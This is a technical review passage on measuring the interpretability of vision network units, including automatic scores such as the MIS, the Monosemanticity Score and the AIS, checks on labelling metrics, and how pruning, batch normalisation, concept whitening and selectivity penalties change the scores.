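Scoring all the units of a network on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average, so Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. People had tested only nine of these networks, so the results for the rest depend on the assumption that DreamSim predicts human answers equally well for them.

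The networks' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every network, and most of the difference between averages came from the worst units. In the networks whose units varied most, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, close to guessing. A higher average after retraining could therefore mean that a network has fewer incomprehensible units, even though its typical unit is no clearer.

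The researchers left out units whose activation never changes, since there is nothing to understand about them. In 22 of the networks, these made up more than 5% of all units. Leaving them out means that pruning or regularising a network can raise its average score without making any unit clearer. Suppose 80 units score 0.90 and 20 score 0.55, for an average of 0.83. If a regulariser switches off the 20 low-scoring units, the average rises to 0.90, although the other 80 haven't changed. Having fewer unclear units may still help someone inspecting the layer.

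More accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Within networks, the average score started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.94, but the researchers calculated this from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides the variation within each group. They also note that width may go together with other properties, such as depth. The result fits the idea that extra channels reduce superposition, but it compares different layers of existing networks, so it doesn't show whether widening a given layer would raise its score.

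The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. Before training, its average MIS was already above 0.5, apparently because many units responded to colour. It jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mainly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy rose. The researchers hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognise. They support this with examples of units whose scores fell sharply. If they are right, a regulariser that merely slows training could raise a network's MIS at a given epoch.

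In a smaller experiment, sparse autoencoders did not clearly improve the average score on a GoogLeNet layer whose channels already averaged 0.91. On a ResNet-50 layer, they raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922, with ten times as many features as channels. The improvement may therefore depend partly on how high the original layer already scores.

### Testing a written description

Text-based scores use a description of what a unit responds to, which a person can read and check. A similarity score doesn't provide one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. A model writes an explanation of a feature from examples of its activity, a prediction test measures how good the explanation is, and the results for single features are combined into an overall score.

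Vision researchers have developed several ways to write the descriptions. MILAN, as Chiaburu and colleagues summarise it, searches for the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions that activate a unit. This is

log p(phrase | regions) − log p(phrase).

The second term penalises phrases that fit almost anything. If "an object" has a probability of 0.2 both for the unit's regions and in general, it scores 0. If "a striped animal" has a probability of 0.05 for those regions and 0.001 in general, it scores log 50, or about 3.9, even though it is the less probable phrase. CLIP-Dissect instead starts with a list of candidate concepts. It uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits each image, then chooses the concept whose scores across the images best match the unit's activity. It needs no labelled images, but it can't find a concept missing from the list.

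Either method can produce a fluent description for a unit that responds to nothing in particular, so the description needs a test. The small "pets" example from Oikarinen and colleagues showed how the choice of formula can favour descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. They developed two general checks from it. Both start with the correct labels for a unit and damage them:

- The missing-labels test deletes each label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
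- The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until the concept has about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall by more than 0.001. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 photographs, and only those 10 show the concept.

| Metric | Correct labels (10) | Labels missing (5 left) | Extra labels (20) |
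|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of active images that show the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision: share of concept images that activate the unit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy: share of images where label and activity agree | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because the unit is inactive and the concept absent in nearly all the images. The extra labels similarly have little effect on AUC because only ten of the 9,990 inactive images are wrongly labeled. Oikarinen and colleagues identify this imbalance as the main cause of failure. When a concept occurs in more than 10% of the images, extra labels change every metric they tested except recall.

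They applied the checks to 18 metrics, using units from vision and language models as well as idealised units. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every test. The table shows the results on real units for the five metrics that passed and five that failed. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across all possible cut-offs.

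| Metric | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

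The last row shows that a poor choice of images can make a good formula less reliable. Top-and-random sampling takes half the images from the unit's strongest activations and half at random, which saves computation. But it also makes the correlation behave more like recall, because so many of the images activate the unit.

These failures affect human tests too. Raters judged Network Dissection's labels by a unit's strongest images, which measures something close to recall, so they could miss an overly broad label. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the forced-choice test as roughly equivalent to AUC, since both measure how well one can tell an active image from an inactive one. A participant who believes that a dog unit responds to all animals will still choose correctly whenever the other query image shows a building. The MIS imitates this test, so it should miss the same kind of error.

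### What passing the checks leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes them, for example, but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. If retraining adds a constant to a unit's activity, its cosine similarity with the concept can change even though the unit responds to the same things. IoU also passes, but its highest possible value depends on the size of the concept, so it is poorly suited to comparing units with different labels.

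In a second evaluation, the researchers used units whose meaning they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Metric | Score on known units | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | Yes |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | Yes |
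| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | Yes |
| Precision | 0.804 | No |
| Recall | 0.672 | No |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random images | 0.661 | No |

Pearson correlation is the best choice here, but IoU is only slightly better than precision, which failed the missing-labels test on more than half the real units. Passing that test is therefore a weak guide to how well a metric will do in practice.

Both evaluations test whether a metric can identify a good description. They do not test whether the concept labels are correct, whether people find the description helpful, or whether a higher average score means that one network is easier to understand than another. A network could also score badly because the model that wrote the descriptions missed what the network's units have in common.

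### How alike a unit's images are

The Monosemanticity Score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, needs neither descriptions nor labels. It builds on the same idea as the 2023 index, but uses all the images instead of the top five. The procedure rescales a unit's activation on each image *n* to a value aₙ between 0 and 1. A separate vision model, usually DINOv2, supplies the cosine similarity sₙₘ of each pair of images. For *N* images, the paper gives the formula

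MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different images. The paper calls this an average weighted by activation, but a weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, Σ aₙ aₘ. The difference is large for units that are rarely active. Here are two invented units measured on 1,000 images.

| Unit | Formula as printed | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Fully active on 10 images with a similarity of 0.9, otherwise silent | 0.00008 | 0.9 |
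| Active at about half strength on everything, average similarity 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

The printed formula gives the unspecific unit a far higher score than the selective one. The paper reports scores up to 1.00 for sparse features, which the printed formula could hardly produce, so the researchers presumably calculated the weighted average.

On CLIP, no original neuron scored above 0.01. When one type of sparse autoencoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, its best features scored between 0.57 and 0.73. With 64 times as many features, the best scored 1.00 at every layer tested. These are maximum scores, and a larger set of features is more likely to include an extreme one. The weighted average also gives a score of almost 1 to a feature that is active on only two nearly identical photographs, although such a feature would explain little about the network.

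The researchers compared the score with human judgement by showing people two sets of images and asking which was more focused on a single thing. The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants, with three answers per question. The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7%, barely better than guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. The overall figure is for differences spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. If retraining changes most units' scores only slightly, people would agree with the score about individual units much less often.

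*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses another model to compare a unit's example images, but reports four separate measures. Clarity is how easy it is to see a common theme in the images, and polysemanticity is whether they have several distinct themes. Similarity is how alike different concepts are, and redundancy is how much a set of concepts repeats itself. Redundancy would be useful after widening a layer, because the layer's average clarity doesn't show how many of its units are duplicates.

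### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score (AIS) from language models to sparse autoencoders for vision. Their version has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on a vision model's representations of image patches.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, caption every square.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and ask it for the common concept.
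4. Give it the captions of five other strong images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the feature's activation in each square.
5. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the 160 predictions and the real activations.

The language model's explanation for one feature was that the feature responds mainly to green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. The activations predicted from this explanation had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations.

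The experiments covered all 27 combinations of three vision models, three image collections and three types of autoencoder, with up to 200 features in each. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Randomly shuffling the captions in one combination lowered the average from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the score does depend on the captions. It also depends on the language model. For the same combination, the score was 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter model, 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter model and 0.33 with a 26-billion-parameter model.

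The user study is much smaller than the one for the Monosemanticity Score. The researchers recruited 21 people and kept 16 who gave usable explanations. These participants explained two features and then predicted activations on 20 images. The researchers excluded six of the images because the feature was inactive everywhere. On the remaining 14, the language model's AIS and the participants' AIS had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which suggests that people and the model find the same images easy or hard. Comparing networks requires the AIS to rank features as people would, and two features are too few to show that it does.

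The captions are another weakness. If LLaVA's caption omits a glint in a window, the language model can't identify glints as what a feature responds to. A low AIS may therefore result from a poor caption, explanation or prediction, as well as from an unclear feature. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer models could use the images directly instead of captions. In a small study, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rate synthetic images for 100 autoencoder features. The people and both AI models rated the same one of three visualisation methods highest. This is encouraging, but agreeing on the best of three methods is much easier than agreeing on which of 100 features are clear.

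### When automatic scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the AIS with the Monosemanticity Score and with structural measures such as sparsity, reconstruction quality and the similarity between a dictionary's atoms. Neither the AIS nor the Monosemanticity Score had a correlation stronger than 0.6 with any other measure. The averages they list for the 27 combinations give a correlation of about −0.33 between the two scores, which isn't significantly different from zero. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can verify interpretability on its own.

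That conclusion is reasonable, but part of the disagreement may come from the Monosemanticity formula. Chiaburu and colleagues used it as printed, and their scores lie between 0.0004 and 0.106, far below those in the original paper. They attribute the gap to their use of image patches, but the missing normalisation could also explain it. The order of their results fits this explanation too, because for every vision model and image collection, the autoencoder type with about 50% of its features active scored highest, followed by those with 20% and 0.8%.

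The two papers report opposite results on whether autoencoders raise the Monosemanticity Score. In the original paper, autoencoder features scored far higher than CLIP's neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues tested four layers of DINOv2 and found that the original units scored slightly higher at all of them. By the AIS, however, the autoencoder features were better at all four layers, scoring 0.35 at the final layer against 0.28 for the original units. The conclusion of a study that reported only one of these scores could therefore depend on which one it used.

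The comparison also uses averages. Two scores may rank 27 autoencoders differently and still agree on which features are clear within each one, or the reverse. An automatic score that works for single features therefore needs a separate check before it is used to compare networks. The MIS has passed both kinds of check, but only against human data from the forced-choice test.

Simple properties of the activations can't replace these scores. In a 2023 study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it. Sparser activations alone are therefore not evidence that a regulariser has made a network more interpretable.

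### Shortcuts in the test items

The format of an automatic test can also reveal the correct answers, though the evidence for this in these sources so far comes only from language models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests in which a language model is given short passages with some words marked and must judge whether the marked words fit a feature's explanation. Most of the passages had been cut so that the feature's strongest activation fell on the centre word. Answering "yes" whenever the centre word was marked, without using the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

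The stored data didn't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. With randomly placed marks on the negative examples, the rule's accuracy was 0.880, and its advantage was no longer significant. But a second rule, which uses only the number of marks, reached 0.969. Chen didn't find that the language models relied on the centre word or that this cue changed the ranking of features. The rules do show that a high score is weak evidence for an explanation unless it exceeds what someone could score without one.

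The vision AIS may have a related problem, because half of its images come from a feature's strongest activations. Suppose a feature is active on 20 of the 80 squares in the five strong images and on none in the random ones. A rule that predicts 1 for every square of a strong image and 0 for every other square would have a correlation of 0.38, although it never locates the feature within an image. This is close to the highest averages Chiaburu and colleagues found. Using this rule requires knowing which images are strong, but even a vague explanation such as "birds near water" might reveal that. Shuffling the captions doesn't test for this shortcut if captions can move between images. A better control would shuffle them only within each image.

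### A judge that resembles the network

Many automatic scores rely on the same few vision models. DreamSim builds on CLIP-style models, LLaVA uses CLIP to process images, and the Monosemanticity Score usually relies on DINOv2. A network could score higher just because it groups images the way the scoring model does. Suppose a network trained on captions has a unit for pumpkins, bats and skeletons, which all appear in Halloween captions. A scoring model also trained on captions might rate these images as similar, while one that compares shapes and colours would not. People might understand the unit once they noticed the theme, so the first model would not necessarily be wrong, but the unit's score would depend on the choice of scoring model.

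The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues offers some evidence of this bias. Among the models trained without labels, CLIP led when CLIP was also used to judge people's descriptions, but it lost that lead when BLIP was used instead. This is one comparison, and BLIP may also be biased.

The evidence on the MIS is more reassuring. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their validation with two other similarity measures in place of DreamSim: LPIPS, which uses AlexNet, and DISTS, which uses VGG-16. All three measures gave similar results for whole networks, but the correlation with human scores for single units was 0.50 with LPIPS, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim. Neither AlexNet nor VGG-16 was among the nine networks tested, so the experiment couldn't show whether LPIPS and DISTS favour the networks they are built on. However, two of the nine were CLIP models, and DreamSim's averages followed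 the human results so closely that any advantage it gave them must have been small. A more direct test would score the same networks using measures built on several model families, and check whether each measure overrates networks from its own family relative to human scores.

Using a different model as the judge avoids scoring a model with its own similarities, but it can make models hard to compare when each has a different judge. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the Monosemanticity Score this way, using similarities from ViT to score DINOv2, from SigLIP to score ViT, and from DINOv2 to score SigLIP. ViT had the highest score in all nine combinations of image collection and autoencoder type. Its features may be clearer, but SigLIP may also produce higher similarities for any two photographs, and the design can't separate these explanations.

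*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found a similar effect in a language model. The paper scored parts of the model by how coherent their favoured words were, and compared two tools for translating activations into words. The newer tool gave higher scores, but it also did so for randomly generated matrices. Without that random baseline, the comparison would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

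## What changes in training did to the measures

Engineers usually change a network's training to make the network more accurate, smaller or faster. If such a change also raises an interpretability score, the gain is more believable than if the training had rewarded that score, because nobody designed the change to raise it. Zhou and colleagues made several such changes to AlexNet and counted the unique detectors in its last convolutional layer.

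### AlexNet trained in several ways

The baseline was an AlexNet trained on Places205 for 300,000 steps.

| Change to the baseline | Networks | Accuracy | Unit matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 3 | 50.0% | Similar numbers of unique detectors and of matched units |
| No dropout | 1 | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| Batch normalisation | 1 | 50.5% | Marked fall |

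The three repeats give a rough idea of how much the count varies by chance. Their counts were close to the baseline's, so differences in starting weights are unlikely to explain a large gap between two AlexNets. They could still explain a small one, and the repeats don't show how much networks vary under the other two settings.

The baseline uses dropout in the fully connected layers above the last convolutional layer. Removing dropout shifted the matches from objects to textures. Human raters had rated texture labels lower, so a layer could keep the same total number of matches and still have worse detectors. The network without dropout was also slightly less accurate, and general overfitting could explain the shift just as well as an effect specific to dropout.

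The rescaling itself can't have caused the fall under batch normalisation, because each unit has its own threshold. The channels must have learned to respond to different things. They may have become mixtures of the baseline's detectors, as Zhou and colleagues' rotation hypothesis predicts, or the network may have learned fewer of Broden's concepts. Using Net2Vec could distinguish between these explanations, because combinations of the layer's channels would still detect rotated concepts well.

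### Longer training and new data

Zhou and colleagues also dissected snapshots of the baseline during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs, though one unit already matched snowy mountains at step 2,446. Units didn't generally become texture or material detectors first, but some switched from one concept to another. One matched roads before cars, and another matched roads before airplanes.

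These snapshots all come from one network and can't separate the effect of training time from that of growing accuracy. A half-trained network may also score poorly on one measure and very well on another. Detectors were only starting to appear in AlexNet after one pass through the data, whereas the Machine Interpretability Score of the ResNet-50 described earlier jumped in the first epoch and then declined.

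Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a different dataset. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 and another from Places365 to ImageNet. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label in the first network and 135 in the second. The number of unique object detectors dropped at first and then kept rising in the network that moved to Places365, while it slowly fell in the one that moved to ImageNet.

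Many of the units that changed concept during training on Places365 switched to one that resembled the old. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31, similar colours in 18 and a similar type of object in 13. Two dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral", and a detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector.

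Some of these changes may affect a unit's label more than its function. The waterfall unit matched "white" and "crystalline" on the way, and when two concepts have nearly the same IoU, a small change in the activations can switch the label. Continuing to train a network on its original photographs would show how many labels change anyway.

### A wider last layer

To test width, Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, and connected its averaged maps directly to the output. In a second version, they also tripled the number of units in the other convolutional layers, except the first. Both networks came within about half a percentage point of the standard AlexNet's accuracy on Places365 and had many more unique detectors.

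The larger number of units could produce much of this gain by itself, as the earlier calculation with 100 concepts showed. The wide networks also lacked the baseline's fully connected layers and dropout. A network with the new output and only 256 units would separate the effect of width from the effect of these other changes.

Widening the last layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, didn't significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it recognise scenes.

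### Pruning weights

Pruning removes weights from a trained network. It might clear away clutter and make the units easier to interpret, or it might force several concepts to share a unit. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested both ideas on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet from three different random starting points. They removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to the values they had early in training, trained the network again, and repeated the cycle. (The paper describes the removed weights as the largest, presumably by mistake.)

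After eight rounds of pruning, with 16.8% of the weights left, the networks were as accurate as before. Network Dissection, here with an IoU cut-off of 0.05, also found about as many matched units and unique concepts among the 2,048 units examined. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy had dropped by one percentage point, and the number of matches was gradually declining. Scenes and objects were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts. Pruning did not improve the counts at any stage.

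All three networks behaved the same way, which makes this one of the better-supported results about a change in training. Removing single weights leaves the number of units unchanged, so the counts remain comparable. Frankle and Bau point out that removing whole filters might give a different result. Their counts could also miss an improvement, because a unit whose IoU rises from 0.06 to 0.2 was already above the cut-off.

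The units were surprisingly stable. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 56% still matched the same one. This may be because each pruned network is reset to the original network's early weights before retraining. If those weights largely determine which concept each unit detects, an unpruned network retrained from them would show similar agreement.

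Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, reached a less reassuring conclusion with a different measure. They repeatedly pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values after each round. They found ten concepts per class with CRAFT, which takes small crops from the images the network assigns to a class and factorises their activations into non-negative directions, one for each concept. They judged by eye how coherent the crops for each direction were. The table gives their results for the class "parachute".

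| Weights removed | Accuracy | Most important concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.15% | Bright canopies against a clear sky, blocks of coloured fabric |
| 10% | 83.08% | Small parachutes in a clear sky, red and white stripes |
| 20% | 84.31% | Canopies in close-up, large patches of blue sky |
| 30% | 85.58% | Canopies start to mix with water, folds and unrelated textures |
| 50% | 84.99% | Further mixing |
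| 70% | 83.99% | Parachutes in the top concept, mostly mixed or irrelevant images in the rest |

Suwal and colleagues tested heatmaps for single predictions by removing the pixels that each heatmap marked as important and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. For one of their two heatmap methods, the marked pixels mattered most at 50% and 70% pruning, even though the concepts were already mixed at those levels. A researcher who tested only those heatmaps might have recommended heavy pruning.

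The evidence for the loss of coherence is thin. It comes from the researchers' own inspection of one class, and they mention no repeated runs. Accuracy varies by 2.5 points between pruning levels without a clear trend, which suggests that the networks also differ for reasons unrelated to pruning. Having a panel judge crops from several classes and several networks, without knowing the pruning level, could show whether the effect is real.

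If the CRAFT result is real, it doesn't necessarily contradict Frankle and Bau. They matched single channels to labels, whereas CRAFT finds directions in activation space. A ResNet-18 is also much smaller than a ResNet-50, so pruning may remove its spare weights sooner. Applying both measures to the same pruned networks would show whether the measure or the network explains the different results.

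In a related experiment, *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, 2026) limited how many features could be active instead of removing weights. The models were image autoencoders with a sparse autoencoder attached, not classifiers. As the number of active features per image fell from 500 to 50, the share of the 8,192 features that almost never activated rose to 34.4% on one set of simple synthetic images and 62.7% on another, while a standard disentanglement score stayed roughly level. Roy and colleagues computed that score on the image autoencoder's ten compressed values but counted inactive features in the sparse autoencoder. Because the two measures cover different parts of the model, one can easily change without the other, though Roy and colleagues call the result a paradox.

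### Filters trained to detect one part

Other researchers made interpretability a goal of training. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in the top convolutional layers to detect one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. They compared each activation map with a set of templates instead of using labels for parts. A map of *n* × *n* positions has *n*² positive templates, one centred on each position, and one negative template for images without the part.

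The added loss is the negative mutual information between a filter's maps and the templates. Minimising it has two effects. The filter should be active for only one category, and within an image of that category it should be active in only one place. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on the map's peak and sets negative results to zero. At a distance *d* from the peak, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, the template is proportional to

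max(1 − 4d/n, −1).

The mask is positive only where *d* is less than *n*/4, so it erases all values at that distance or farther. On a map of 12 × 12 positions, it keeps at most 13 of the 144 values.

Zhang and colleagues used two measures, part matching and location deviation. In part matching, a filter matches a part in an image if their IoU exceeds 0.2. The filter's score for that part is the share of images showing the part in which it matches, and each filter is given its highest score across parts. Location deviation measures how much the distance between the peak of the filter's map and a landmark, such as the head, varies across images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Both measures are averaged over six animal categories, with a separate network for each.

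| Architecture | Part matching: ordinary | Part matching: modified | Location deviation: ordinary | Location deviation: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |

Part matching improved in 23 of the 24 combinations of architecture and category, so chance can't explain the gain. The mask might explain some of the gain, because Zhang and colleagues measured the maps after applying the mask. Suppose a filter responds strongly to a cat's head and slightly less to its legs. The mask deletes the response to the legs, so the filter looks like a head detector even though its weights haven't changed. The modified networks also had one more convolutional layer than the ordinary ones.

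The lower location deviation is better evidence that the filters themselves changed. It depends only on the position of the peak, which the mask leaves in place, and the loss never uses the landmarks. The measure isn't fully independent of the loss, though, because the loss rewards maps with a single peak. Neither measure captures the variety of parts that the filters detect. If every filter in a layer detected heads, part matching could still be perfect, and Zhang and colleagues found that their filters usually encoded heads. To support the claim that people can understand the filters, they present example images rather than a test on participants.

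The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Accuracy fell for networks that separated one category from everything else, for example from 98.66% to 95.39% for VGG-16 on the same six categories. It rose for networks that distinguished several categories, in one case from 81.93% to 88.03%.

### Axes assigned to concepts

After finding that batch normalisation reduced the number of interpretable units, Zhou and colleagues called for ways to keep its benefits without this loss. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaced a batch normalisation layer with a module that uses rotation to create matches between units and concepts rather than destroy them.

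The module first subtracts the mean activation vector μ and multiplies the result by a matrix W. This whitening step gives every channel a variance of 1 and removes all correlations between channels. Any rotation of whitened activations is still white, so the rotation can serve another purpose. Training chooses perpendicular axes q₁, …, q_k, one for each of *k* concepts, to maximise

Σ_j (average of q_j · W(z − μ) over the example images of concept *j*),

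where z is a vector of activations. In other words, images of beds should have high values on the "bed" axis. Training alternates between this objective, which adjusts only the rotation, and ordinary classification, which adjusts the other weights.

Chen and colleagues added the module to four trained scene classifiers and trained them for one more epoch, using three randomly chosen object concepts in each of five runs. Average accuracy changed little, by between −0.6 and +0.2 points.

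When the module was in a late layer of ResNet-18, the images with the highest values on an axis showed the concept assigned to it. But when the module was in the second layer, the top images for the "airplane" axis tended to show white or grey objects on a blue background. Chen and colleagues think this helps show how the network builds up the concept. It also means an axis trained on pictures of airplanes, and named after them, may detect something else.

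The main measure of separation is the ratio of the cosine similarity between images of different concepts to that between images of the same concept. The average ratio fell from 0.94 in a standard ResNet-18 to 0.35 with the module. This improvement probably comes from the whitening, perhaps partly from subtracting the mean, rather than from aligning the axes with concepts. The concept objective adjusts only the rotation, and rotating activation vectors leaves the cosine similarities between them unchanged. A network whitened without any concept labels might do just as well on this measure and would be a useful control.

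In an independent check, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) trained a concept-whitening network to recognise whether a handwritten digit is less than 4. The network had axes assigned to the concepts "1" and "2", and other axes left free to represent "3". It met all three criteria that Chen and colleagues had set for pure concepts, but a classifier could still predict any of the three concepts from any axis, assigned or free.

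Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons:

- The purity criteria reduce each axis's activation map to a single number. The maps (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same average, for instance, but the next layer receives the whole map and can treat them differently.
- Values without any correlation can still depend on each other. If one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a second axis always equals its square, their correlation is zero, although the first value determines the second.

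The leak affected the explanations too. When Mahinpei and colleagues used the axes to estimate how much each concept mattered for the prediction, their estimates didn't match the known importances.

Such leaks also occur without whitening. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit is a four and a five, then trained a second network to predict from these whether the digit is odd. The dataset contained no fours or fives, so the true concept labels were always "no" and would have allowed only 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%. The probability of being a four also reflects how much a digit resembles a four, which varies among the other digits. The oracle impurity score of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measures leaks of this kind, so it is a natural second measure for a network trained on concept labels.

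### Maps assigned to classes

Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, changed the architecture instead of adding a loss. Their Feature-Align CNN tries to keep the same kind of content in the same channel from the first layer to the last. Each layer L computes

X_L = ReLU((1 − 1/L) X_{L−1} + (1/L) tanh(F(X_{L−1}))),

where F stands for the layer's convolutions, tanh limits their output to between −1 and 1, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. At the end, each class has its own group of channels, and its score is the average of all the values in their maps. There are no weights between the last maps and the classes.

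Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, weights each channel's map by how strongly the class score depends on it. In this design, the weight is the same for all of a class's own channels and zero for the others, so averaging the class's maps gives exactly its Grad-CAM heatmap. The perfect correlation between the two heatmaps therefore follows from the architecture and doesn't show how understandable the channels are.

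The design also explains part of the resemblance between maps at different depths. Apart from the ReLU steps and the shrinking of the maps, X_L is the average of the outputs of the first L layers. Half of the outputs averaged at layer 24 are therefore also averaged at layer 12, so some similarity between the maps at those layers is inevitable.

The network reached 81.78% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 76.98% for the same network without the two changes and 83.44% for a ResNet-18 with standard training. To test the heatmaps, Farvardin and Chapman removed pixels in the order the maps suggested and tracked accuracy. The maps did better than a random order, but with up to 20% of the pixels removed, they did worse than two slower methods that hide parts of the image and measure the effect. This test is separate from the measure built into the design, but it tests whether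 a map marks the pixels that matter for a class. The main results include no test of whether single channels match concepts such as "wheel", or whether people understand them.

### Raising and lowering class selectivity

A channel that serves only one class is an extreme case of class selectivity, which some researchers treat as a sign that a unit has a clear meaning. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need it. For each unit they averaged the activation map of every image and then took the mean for each class. The selectivity index is

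SI = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the mean for the class that activates the unit most and m₂ is the mean over all the other classes. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

The index measures something narrower than interpretability. Here are four invented units for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include six kinds of animal, as well as cars and trucks. Each unit activates at 1 for the classes it responds to and 0 for the rest.

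| What the unit responds to | m₁ | m₂ | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cars and trucks | 1 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Frogs and trucks | 1 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| All six animals | 1 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The index can't distinguish a detector for road vehicles from a detector for an odd mix of frogs and trucks, and it gives a perfect animal detector a low score.

Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average selectivity index from the loss that training minimises, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each setting, far more than any other study in this section.

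In ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity with α at −1 lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With the index at 0.12, accuracy was still no different from that of networks trained without the penalty. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the index could fall by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. VGG-16 lost about one percentage point when its index fell by a factor of ten.

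Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested. In ResNet-18, even the smallest positive α lowered accuracy significantly, and an α of 5 reduced it to about 25%. Units that are inactive on most images would also have a high selectivity index, so Leavitt and Morcos checked for this. They found that most units were still active on at least 80% of images after accuracy had begun to fall.

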